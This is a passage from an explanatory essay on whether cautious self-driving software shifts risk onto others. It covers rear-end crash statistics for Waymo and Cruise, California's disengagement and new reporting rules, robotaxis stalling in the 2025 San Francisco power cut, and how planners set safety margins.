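| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |

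Location affects the rate, since human drivers were hit about twice as often in business areas as overall. Waymo's rate was about a third higher than the human rate in business areas, a difference that chance could explain. Cruise's was more than six times the human rate in urban areas. However, the urban figure is based on only about five crashes, and central San Francisco is denser than most American cities.

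Goodall also separated the crashes by whether the test car was moving. Other vehicles hit stationary test cars 8.9 times per million miles and moving ones 8.4 times. For human drivers in business areas, the rates were 1.8 when stationary and 6.5 when moving. The test cars' higher crash rate therefore came mainly from crashes when they had stopped, and Goodall concluded that where and when they stopped was a more likely cause than how hard they braked.

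That conclusion fits Waymo much better than Cruise. Of the Waymo cars hit from behind, 79% were stopped, compared with 30% of the Cruise cars. Applied to the rates in the table, these shares give Waymo roughly 8 crashes per million miles while stopped and 2 while moving. The rate while moving is well below the human rate for moving cars in business areas. Cruise had roughly 13 crashes per million miles while stopped and 31 while moving. Four years later, Cruise recalled its software because its cars braked unexpectedly. Unexpected braking may also have caused these early crashes, although dense traffic probably contributed.

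Many of the stationary cars were turning right when another vehicle hit them. Self-driving cars come to a complete stop at stop signs and before turning right at a red light, where human drivers often just slow down. A driver behind who is looking left for a gap in the traffic may assume that the car in front has already gone. Stopping completely is a kind of caution, but it isn't uncertainty inflation, because the car stops to obey the law. Goodall had no figures for human drivers making the same turns, so we can't tell from these data how many of the crashes happened because the self-driving car stopped completely.

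### Waymo's driverless taxis

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles that the company's taxis drove with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. It estimates that human drivers would have had 181 more injury crashes than the taxis did over the same distance on the same types of road in the same cities.

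Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead in 17 fewer injury crashes but were hit from behind in 8 more, leaving 9 fewer rear-end injury crashes. The 8 extra crashes made little difference to the overall reduction, which would have been 189 without them instead of 181. Kusano and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in any of eleven crash types, but their front-to-rear type doesn't separate crashes by which vehicle was hit from behind, so this result doesn't show whether the 8 extra crashes were due to chance.

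Waymo publishes newer figures on its website. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. The difference is about 0.30 crashes per million miles, up from 0.16 in the earlier study, although Waymo has since moved into new areas and the human benchmark has changed with them.

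Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles works out to about 182 crashes, and the 88 front-to-rear crashes are about 48% of them. For human drivers, the expected share is about 17%. Waymo's share is higher because its other crashes fell much further than its front-to-rear crashes did. At intersections, for example, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles, where 404 were expected. A large share of rear-end crashes, like the 73% in California, therefore doesn't show that a car is hit from behind unusually often.

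### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a separate analysis by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They compared Waymo's reportable crashes with police records for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

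| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 22 | 91% lower |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 22 | 40% lower |

The first difference is far too large to be due to chance. The second could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher.

The result also depends on the researchers' judgement. Across all companies, including cars with safety drivers, they classed 209 of 262 front-to-rear crashes as too minor for most people to report. If they had judged nine more of Waymo's struck-from-behind crashes reportable, its advantage would have disappeared. They checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, which they found in 16% of the crashes they classed as unreportable and 68% of those they were sure were reportable. They therefore probably made errors in both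 directions, some of which would have made Waymo look worse than it was.

Waymo's newer totals don't separate crashes in which its car was hit from behind from those in which it hit the vehicle ahead, but a rough estimate is possible. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one vehicle in front and one behind, so human drivers would be hit from behind in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85. If Waymo hits the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers do, it would have done so in about 8 of its 88 crashes. Another vehicle would have hit the Waymo in the other 80, which is close to the 85 for human drivers.

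This estimate is sensitive to how many crashes human drivers fail to report. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 85 to about 57, and Waymo's 80 would be 40% higher than it. The two rates would be equal if about 28% of crashes went unreported, which is only slightly below the assumed 32%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates.

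Empty taxis make injury counts even harder to interpret. According to Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in reportable crashes had nobody on board. A rear-end crash can't injure anyone inside an empty taxi, so a count of injury crashes understates how often they are hit.

Counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed avoids much of this difficulty, since airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car, and Waymo applies no correction for unreported crashes to these counts. Waymo reports 34 front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with 57 expected for human drivers. The same rough split gives about 31 crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo, compared with 29 for human drivers. All these estimates use the 91% figure, which is based on only two crashes. They suggest that other drivers hit Waymo's cars about as often as they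 hit human-driven ones, and rule out anything like the fivefold difference in Goodall's overall figures.

### Rarely the one behind

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes driverless cars from every company that files federal crash reports. It covers rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024 that caused a visible injury, set off an airbag or led to a tow. For every 100 of these crashes in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car from behind, there were about 12 in which a self-driving car hit the vehicle ahead. Human drivers hit the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit from behind.

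This pattern was already visible in 2020, when *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* listed only one crash in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead, over 6.1 million miles of supervised testing. That crash was simulated to show what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over, and it began when another driver cut in and braked.

A ratio of 12 to 100 could mean that self-driving cars rarely hit anyone, that other drivers hit them unusually often, or both. Jang looked for signs of the second possibility by checking whether the cars were moving at impact. About 52% of the self-driving cars were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven cars. Jang argues that this gives no sign that driving style, such as abrupt braking, makes other drivers hit self-driving cars more often. But these figures can't rule out that effect, because a car hit while braking is still moving,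 so abrupt braking would also lower the share of stationary cars.

Data on human-driven cars weaken the argument from Goodall's stationary cars. In the camera study, about 17% of the human-driven cars hit from behind had stopped, compared with 65% in the police records that Jang used. Police records leave out minor bumps, and the two sources classify movement differently, so both figures could be right. But whether self-driving cars seem unusually likely to be stationary when hit depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with.

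### Caution, inattention and busy streets

Most rear-end crashes happen only if the driver behind is following too closely or looking away. A small simulation with invented numbers shows why the behavior of the car in front can still be partly to blame.

A self-driving car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) brakes to a stop, with another car 15 m behind it. The driver behind can brake at 6 m/s² and reacts in 1 s if attentive. A distracted driver looks up at a random moment within the next 2 s and then takes the same 1 s to react. If the self-driving car brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind has 1.5 s to start braking. If it brakes at 3 m/s², the driver has 2.3 s to do so.

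| Drivers who are distracted | Crashes per 1,000 hard stops (6 m/s²) | Crashes per 1,000 gentler stops (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 33 |
| 5% | 38 | 17 |

In this simulation, attentive drivers never hit the self-driving car, so every crash involves a distracted driver. If the car brakes half as hard, more than half of the crashes are prevented, even with the same drivers behind it. Halving the number of distracted drivers has nearly the same effect. Of these two factors, the car's designers can change only the braking, even though the law may blame the driver behind.

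Crash counts alone can't show how a car brakes. The same 33 crashes could come from 1,000 gentle stops or about 440 hard ones, and the public data include crashes and miles but not stops.

The effect of busy streets is easier to test. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares crash rates within San Francisco and reports that self-driving cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, including ride-hailing drivers. This like-for-like comparison removes most of the apparent difference, as it did for Waymo in Mountain View. But it covers all types of crash, so self-driving cars could match human drivers overall and still be hit from behind more often.

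The best evidence that caution gets self-driving cars hit from behind comes from individual crashes. For example, two motorcycles hit Zoox cars that had braked hard needlessly. But such cases mostly involve false hazards rather than deliberately inflated uncertainty, and they don't show what share of struck-from-behind crashes needless braking causes.

### Red-light cameras and automatic braking

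Red-light cameras have changed the mix of crashes in a similar way. They discourage drivers from running red lights, which can cause violent collisions with crossing traffic, but they also make some drivers brake suddenly when the light turns yellow.

Council, Persaud and colleagues evaluated red-light cameras at 132 intersections for the US Federal Highway Administration (*Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras*, 2005). They compared the number of crashes with an estimate of how many would have happened without the cameras.

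| Crash type | Expected without cameras | Observed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle, all | 1,542 | 1,163 | −25% |
| Rear-end, all | 2,521 | 2,896 | +15% |
| Right-angle, with definite injury | 351 | 296 | −16% |
| Rear-end, with definite injury | 131 | 163 | +24% |

The cameras prevented 379 right-angle crashes and added 375 rear-end ones, so the total barely changed. But they prevented 55 right-angle crashes that injured people and added only 32 rear-end crashes that did. Right-angle crashes also tend to cause more severe injuries. After accounting for the cost of each type of crash, the evaluation found a modest overall benefit.

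Newer studies disagree about whether this trade-off is worthwhile. A 2020 Campbell Collaboration review that pooled many studies found that red-light cameras reduced right-angle crashes by 24% and all injury crashes by 20%, while rear-end crashes rose by 19%. A study of Houston published the same year by the economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher found that after voters had the cameras removed, right-angle crashes rose by 26% and other crashes fell by 18%. It found no evidence that the cameras had reduced the total number of crashes or injuries.

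Automatic emergency braking is a closer comparison, because it also brakes without waiting for the driver. In a 2017 study for IIHS, Jessica Cicchino found that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 50% less often than the same models without them, but were hit from behind about 20% more often. If a group of cars would otherwise have hit the vehicle ahead 100 times and been hit from behind 100 times, those numbers would become 50 and 120, for a total of 170 crashes instead of 200.

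More recent figures suggest that automatic braking systems are getting better at avoiding the vehicle ahead. In 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a joint project of carmakers and the US government, reported that the systems reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 52% in 2021 to 2023 models, up from 46% in 2015 to 2017 models. These figures don't measure how often the cars are hit from behind. Researchers who lack mileage data sometimes use struck-from-behind crashes to estimate how much a group of cars is driven, as Jang did. If automatic braking makes those crashes more common, this method will overestimate how much the cars are driven and make the system look better than it is.

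### When is it fair to move the risk?

A red-light camera makes drivers more likely to brake at a yellow light, so they are less likely to hit crossing traffic but more likely to be hit from behind. The same braking causes both effects, so preventing the first kind of crash means accepting some extra crashes of the second kind. Nobody has shown such a link for Waymo. Its cars avoid most intersection crashes, but that may be due to better sensors and constant attention, neither of which requires the car to brake in a way that surprises the driver behind. The 8 extra struck-from-behind crashes in the 2025 study may therefore not have been necessary to achieve the reduction of 181 injury crashes.

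Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars prevent far more harm than they add, but software that avoided the same intersection crashes and braked more smoothly might do even better. A fall in total harm is a good reason to allow the cars on the road, but a company should still reduce the risk it has moved onto others.

It also matters who bears that risk. Sudden braking endangers motorcyclists most, but Waymo reports 8 injury crashes involving them, compared with 43 expected. For cyclists the figures are 9 and 65, and for pedestrians 7 and 93. None of these groups seems to have become less safe so that the others could be safer. But a group's total can fall while some of its members, such as motorcyclists who often ride close behind taxis, face a new danger.

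In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging a risky policy by what each person could expect beforehand. On this view, a vaccination programme that will predictably harm a few people can still be fair to everyone, as long as it improves each person's prospects. Most people on a city street are sometimes behind a self-driving car and sometimes crossing in front of one. If their overall risk falls, then before they know which situation they will be in, they have a reason to accept the extra risk of a rear-end crash. The argument is weaker for anyone who is nearly always behind one.

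Critics of this approach reply that the person who is eventually hurt still has a complaint, even if the odds were better beforehand. That complaint is stronger if the braking was needless. A motorcyclist injured because the software misread a cyclist has a stronger complaint than one injured because the car stopped for a child, since the needless stop protected no one.

When a driver causes a rear-end crash by following too closely, that fault can justify making them pay for the damage, but their injuries still count as harm. The crash can also injure people who did nothing wrong, such as a passenger in the taxi or a child in the car behind.

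Crash severity also matters for fairness, because moving risk from fatal collisions to minor ones is much easier to defend than moving it between equally serious crashes. Most of the California crashes that Goodall studied happened at low speed and did little damage. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% of those in Waymo's federal reports changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo also had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected, a larger reduction than for injury crashes in general.

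All these totals leave out the transferred risk of crashes that a car causes without being touched. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle, to match how police records count vehicles. If a Waymo car brakes needlessly and a motorcyclist swerves around it into a parked van, that crash doesn't appear in the comparison. The figures for human drivers have the same gap, so it would distort the result only if self-driving cars cause such crashes more or less often than people do. Nobody has measured whether they do, although the federal reports cover some crashes that a self-driving car allegedly contributed to without being touched.

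## What do disengagements and stalled robotaxis show about caution?

Crash records leave out the collisions that safety drivers prevent by taking over, and most of the problems that stalled cars cause. California collected reports of takeovers until 2026, but the reports did not separate takeovers that prevented a crash from those that drivers made just in case. The evidence on stalled robotaxis is more useful. They have seldom caused crashes, but they have blocked emergency crews. In December 2025, a precaution that had worked during small power cuts left Waymo cars stalled in the streets of San Francisco during a large one.

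### What California counted

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control during testing. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, says companies had to report a switch if the technology had failed or if "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over immediately.

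The second condition left a lot to judgement. The safety driver decided when to take over, and the company then decided whether safety had required it. Even the regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), described the rule more broadly than its wording suggests. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the new rules, says that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that followed the rule's wording would have reported fewer disengagements than one that followed this description, even if their cars drove identically.

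Reported disengagement rates ranged from about two per 10,000 miles to three per mile. Four imaginary companies show why such rates are weak evidence about software. Their numbers are all per 1,000 miles.

| Company | Difficult situations | Software mistakes | Necessary takeovers | Precautionary takeovers | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good software, hard streets | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
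| B: poor software, easy streets | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: poor software, hard streets, reluctant driver | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: good software, hard streets, cautious driver | 100 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

A, B and C report the same rate, although C's driver leaves nine in ten mistakes uncorrected. D looks ten times worse than C, but D's software makes a tenth as many mistakes on equally hard streets. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

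California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the press release for the last annual reports, states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers. Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and September 2025, so the reports missed a large part of the state's automated driving.

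### Who took over, and why

Researchers have nevertheless used the reports to study why automated driving stops. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, treated every disengagement as a safety-critical failure and analysed what triggered it. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, compared disengagements started by people with those started by the system, and found that people started more. The system usually disengaged because of planning problems or faults in the hardware or software.

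*Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, an article from the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, describes an analysis of California's disengagement reports from 2014 to 2019. Drivers started more than 80% of the disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution because they did not trust the system enough. If none of those takeovers had been necessary, excluding them would have cut the reported rate by a factor of at least five. But some of the uncomfortable drivers were probably right to be worried.

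The trend over time is just as hard to interpret. As the cars covered more miles, the system gave up control less often, while drivers took over slightly more often. DEKRA suggests that drivers may have lost confidence in the technology, or that experience had taught them its limits. In the first case the extra takeovers would be mostly needless, and in the second many would be useful.

A disengagement count also does not show whether the car was too cautious or not cautious enough. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports that people may switch automation off when they sense discomfort, anger or embarrassment in passengers or other road users. The count goes up by one whether a driver takes over because the car is about to hit a cyclist or because it is holding up other drivers, who are honking.

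Taking over does not guarantee safety either. In 18 of the 122 struck-from-behind crashes that Goodall counted as autonomous, the car had switched to manual control just before the impact. Some of these drivers may have taken over because they saw the other vehicle coming. Others may have taken over because their car had already stopped, since in many of the late switches the car never moved between the takeover and the crash.

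A company can find out whether a takeover was necessary by replaying the scene in simulation without it, as Waymo did for its 2020 safety report. The categories used by Boggs and colleagues and those in DEKRA's article can't show whether a takeover was necessary, because they record only who acted and why.

### The reports that replaced them

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that abolish disengagement reports. Companies must now report three kinds of event, along with crashes and miles driven.

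| Event | What counts | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a safety driver, and deployed cars that need a person ready to take over |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active lane and cannot go on until someone retrieves or drives it | Driverless tests and deployed driverless cars |
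| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 m/s and brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | All tests, but not deployed cars |

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports.

The DMV first planned to keep disengagement reports and make them more detailed. California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026) includes the abandoned wording, which would have required companies to classify the main cause of each disengagement, with separate categories for errors of perception, prediction and motion planning. Companies objected that many disengagements had routine causes and little to do with safety, and the DMV accepted this. No longer reporting precautionary takeovers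 removes the main reason for company D's bad figure, but the proposed categories would have helped researchers tell a mistaken prediction from an overcautious plan.

The new system-failure report could also miss bad decisions by software that is working as designed. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A company might not count a takeover for that reason as a response to a malfunction, even if the takeover was necessary. The draft prohibits companies from omitting a failure because a simulation suggests it was harmless. But it does not require them to report simulation results, which would separate necessary takeovers from precautionary ones.

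Braking reports could be the first regular public record of needless stops. Companies must state what type of object triggered the braking, how far away it was, how fast the car was closing on it and how much speed the car lost. The draft lists "no recognized object" as a possible answer, which would point to some cases where the car braked for a hazard that wasn't there.

The DMV narrowed this report too. It did not want the public to mistake prompt, appropriate braking for a safety problem, and it argued that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. The federal investigations suggest that slower streets matter too, since Cruise's hard braking in cities led to crashes while Tesla's milder slowdowns on highways apparently did not. A street with a 50 km/h limit, like the one with the parked van, falls below the 35 mph threshold. The reports also leave out Waymo's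 commercial service and do not have to include the distance to the vehicle behind.

### Standing still in traffic

A robotaxi can stall out of caution, like the freezing robot, but also because of a hardware fault or a lost connection. In its investigation of Cruise's hard braking, NHTSA also examined immobilised cars, using data from Cruise and five other operators. None of the cases it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury, and it concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped and how visible it was. The cars switched on their hazard lights automatically, which made them easier to see.

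This is evidence that a stopped robotaxi is less dangerous to the traffic around it than one that brakes suddenly. Its strength depends on how many stops NHTSA reviewed, which is not in the closing summary. Even with no crashes in 1,000 stops, the true crash rate could still be about 0.3%.

A stopped car can also do harm without a collision. The California State Assembly paper recounts that in August 2023, days after Cruise won approval to run a 24-hour commercial service, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. The paper doesn't say how long the responders were delayed or whether the delays harmed any patients. These incidents don't contradict NHTSA's finding, because the worst consequence of a blocked ambulance would appear in hospital records, not crash reports.

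San Francisco's transportation authority had complained about the same problem in a January 2023 letter opposing the citywide expansion of Waymo's service. The letter described emergency calls about self-driving cars that had stopped in traffic lanes for minutes to hours. Many of the reported incidents were on downtown streets, bus and tram routes, and the 12% of streets where more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen. A stop on one of these streets obstructs more people than one on a quiet side road. However, the authority's figures included only incidents that someone noticed and called in, so busy streets may be over-represented, and the true number was probably much higher.

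People can exploit this kind of caution too. In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A human driver would have got out and removed the cone.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

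Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and takes its turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests a "confirmation check" before it goes, and so many cars did this at once that requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

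A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 600 cars are driving in the affected area, each reaches a dark junction every 6 minutes, and one junction in five prompts a request. Each moving car then sends a request every 30 minutes, so the fleet at first sends 20 a minute. If each request takes one staff member a minute, ten staff can answer only 10 a minute.

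The queue eventually levels off, because a waiting car sends no new requests. This happens when 300 cars are still moving and together send 10 requests a minute. The other 300 are stationary, and each waits about 30 minutes for an answer. If the power cut had affected only 60 cars, they would have sent 2 requests a minute, and the same staff would have answered almost at once.

This may be why the precaution had caused so little trouble before. Waymo says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when the service was new, and that they worked during smaller power cuts. A designer considering one car at one dark junction would expect a second opinion to delay it by perhaps a minute. The delays become serious only when a shared cause makes many cars request checks at once. In Cohen and Hutter's theory, the pessimistic agent can also hand a difficult decision to its mentor, but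 it never has to queue behind hundreds of other agents.

According to an analysis published by the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing a jam like that may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate problem. Answering the first request in the queue does not help if the car that sent it is stuck behind another car still waiting for help.

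The California State Assembly paper reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, for a total of at least 53 hours. They made roughly one such stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, although ordinary gridlock may account for some of the stops. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in stages.

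Waymo caused only part of the chaos. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city's emergency department asked residents to stay at home. The episode also doesn't prove that the checks made the cars less safe overall, because some checks may have stopped a car from pulling out in front of a driver who ignored a dark signal. Waymo has not published how often a check changed what the car was about to do, so nobody outside the company can compare the collisions avoided with the delays.

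Waymo's remedy is to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". If a car has data showing that the whole district has lost power, it has less reason to treat a dark traffic light as a possible misreading. This should reduce needless requests without simply making the cars take more risks. But some requests presumably concern the other drivers at the junction, and information about the power cut does not make those drivers more predictable.

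Officials have concentrated on how quickly companies respond. Since July 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), emergency officials can also close an area to self-driving cars, and a company then has two minutes to order its fleet to leave. An order will not free a car that is boxed in or waiting for permission to cross, so the rule works best if officials use it before a queue forms.

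Many stops like those in December might not appear in the new immobilisation reports. A stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips, and a car that waits 30 minutes for a confirmation and then drives on by itself does not seem to meet the definition. Companies will have to report whether several immobilised cars were blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other, but only for cars that meet the definition.

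### When the fallback injures someone

The usual solution for cars that stop in traffic is to have them pull over. The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8* requires companies to explain how a car will come to a controlled stop after a failure and how it will move a safe distance from the active lanes where practicable. Pulling over protects everyone in most breakdowns.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 m).

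Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. According to NHTSA, the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise said a car with the new software would have remained stationary. After allegations that Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging, the DMV withdrew the company's permit to run driverless cars and never restored it.

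The car needed to allow for a danger it had not confirmed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staying in the lane carries an expected harm of 1 unit, from rear impacts and blocked traffic. Pulling over carries 0.1, plus 100 if somebody is under the car. If *p* is the probability that somebody is there, pulling over is better only while

0.1 + 100 × *p* < 1,

which means while *p* is below 0.9%. After a flat tyre, the probability is practically zero and the car should clear the lane. After a collision with a pedestrian, or with something the software cannot identify, it is far higher than 0.9%, and the car should stay still until someone has looked.

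The possibility that a person might be under the car is a hypothetical hazard, like those designers add for the space behind a parked van. Assuming the hazard is real is much easier to justify after a collision, because the car has already stopped and collisions are rare. Staying still doesn't force the driver behind to react suddenly, and NHTSA's review suggests that it seldom leads to another crash. But a stopped car can block an ambulance, including the one coming for the injured person, so it also needs remote staff who answer quickly.

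## How can designers decide how much uncertainty to add?

The pull-over decision depended on one number because the car was already stopped and had only two options. A moving car needs a margin in metres throughout a manoeuvre. Engineers can choose the risk they will tolerate and calculate the clearance it requires, or they can measure how wrong past predictions were and use that error as the margin. Either method can give a much larger margin than they intended, and neither accounts for the harm that the margin causes.

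### How a 1% limit grows

A chance constraint caps the probability of a collision. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist, and the error in the predicted gap between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. To limit the chance of contact at any single moment to 1%, the car must plan a gap of 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.70 m.

If overtaking takes ten seconds and the software checks the gap every tenth of a second, the designers' 1% limit has to cover 100 checks together. They usually rely on the union bound, which *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) calls Boole's inequality. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so a limit of 0.01% per check keeps the total at or below 1%. Each check then needs 3.72 standard deviations, or 1.12 m. If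 an engineer also enters the standard deviation as 0.45 m to be safe, the gap becomes 1.67 m, and the car stays behind the cyclist on a street with 1.5 m to spare.

Whether 3.72 is too strict depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, the total risk is 0.995%, almost exactly the designers' limit. But a tracker that places the cyclist 20 cm too far away will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later. If one error lasts for the whole manoeuvre, the 100 checks fail together or not at all. The total risk is then 0.01%, a hundredth of the limit, and a gap of 0.70 m would have been enough. Like the rectangular sets that caused the junction planner to go wrong, the union bound does not account for links between errors.

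*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) points out that splitting the risk limit among possible failures adds no unnecessary caution if no two failures can happen together, and argues that it adds very little when the limit is below 1%. The second claim holds when errors are independent, but not when a single error persists.

Designers can recover some of the lost space by dividing the risk unequally. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) notes that an equal split is simple but generally conservative. Suppose the car is alongside the cyclist for ten of the 100 checks and many metres away for the rest, when the risk is practically zero. Those ten checks can share the whole 1%. Each gets 0.1%, which requires a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, or 0.93 m instead of 1.12 m.

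*Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) credits Ono and Williams with a procedure that finds such a split by repeatedly moving risk away from checks that have room to spare. The procedure has to start from a path that already passes every check, so it cannot help a planner that has frozen. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes a method that gives the spare risk to failing checks, which can make a rejected path acceptable.

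### When more uncertainty looks like less risk

Inflating the uncertainty can also make a planner accept a path it would otherwise reject. Suppose a robot's path leads to the spot where a pedestrian is most likely to be, and they collide if they come within 0.5 m of each other. If the pedestrian's predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.25 m in each direction, the calculated chance of a collision is 86%. Raising the standard deviation to 1 m lowers that chance to 12%, and raising it to 4 m lowers it to 0.8%, because the prediction now spreads the pedestrian over such a large area that any one spot is probably empty. If the planner's limit is a 1% chance of collision, it accepts the path only when the standard deviation is 4 m.

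Engineers call this probability dilution. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) describes it in satellite tracking. If the uncertainty in the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined size, the analyst always calculates at least a 99.5% chance that they are safe, even when they are about to collide.

Robots that cap risk can make the same mistake. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, simulated such a robot in a corridor with pedestrians. They report that overstated uncertainty can make a robot freeze, and that extreme overstatement can dilute the calculated risk to below the limit, which encourages unsafe movement.

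A rule that keeps the robot a set number of standard deviations away from obstacles avoids dilution, because its margin grows with the uncertainty until the robot freezes. Designers therefore need to know which form of limit their planner uses before they can predict whether adding uncertainty will make the robot more or less cautious. They also need to check the estimates against outcomes. Serfling and colleagues note that in several studies of chance constraints, collisions were much rarer than the limit allowed, which suggests that the margins were wider than necessary.

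### Taking the margin from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin from recorded errors and does not assume a bell curve. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, describe the standard calculation, which for a limit *ε* on the chance of a miss goes as follows:

1. Run the predictor on *K* past cases that it was not trained on, and record how far each person ended up from the predicted position.
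2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error in position (*K* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up.
4. Use that error as the margin around each new prediction.

If designers have 99 past errors and accept at most a 10% chance that a new error exceeds the margin, they set the margin to the 90th smallest past error. If that is 0.6 m, the robot plans to stay at least 0.6 m from where it expects each person to be. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 past errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin.

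A strict limit requires a lot of data. With fewer than 99 recorded errors, a 1% limit gives an infinite margin, and the robot cannot move. A 0.01% limit, which is each check's share in the overtaking example, requires at least 9,999 errors. Designers can avoid splitting the limit among checks by recording only the largest error from each past journey, as Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) do in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. A single margin then covers the whole journey, and errors that persist do not inflate it.

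Measured margins can be much smaller than assumed ones. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) compares the two for robots working beside people, taking the assumed margins from an industrial standard, ISO 13855. The regions based on measured margins had 7.6 times less volume at the median, which for a sphere means about half the radius. The person's joints were outside these smaller regions only 0.016% of the time.

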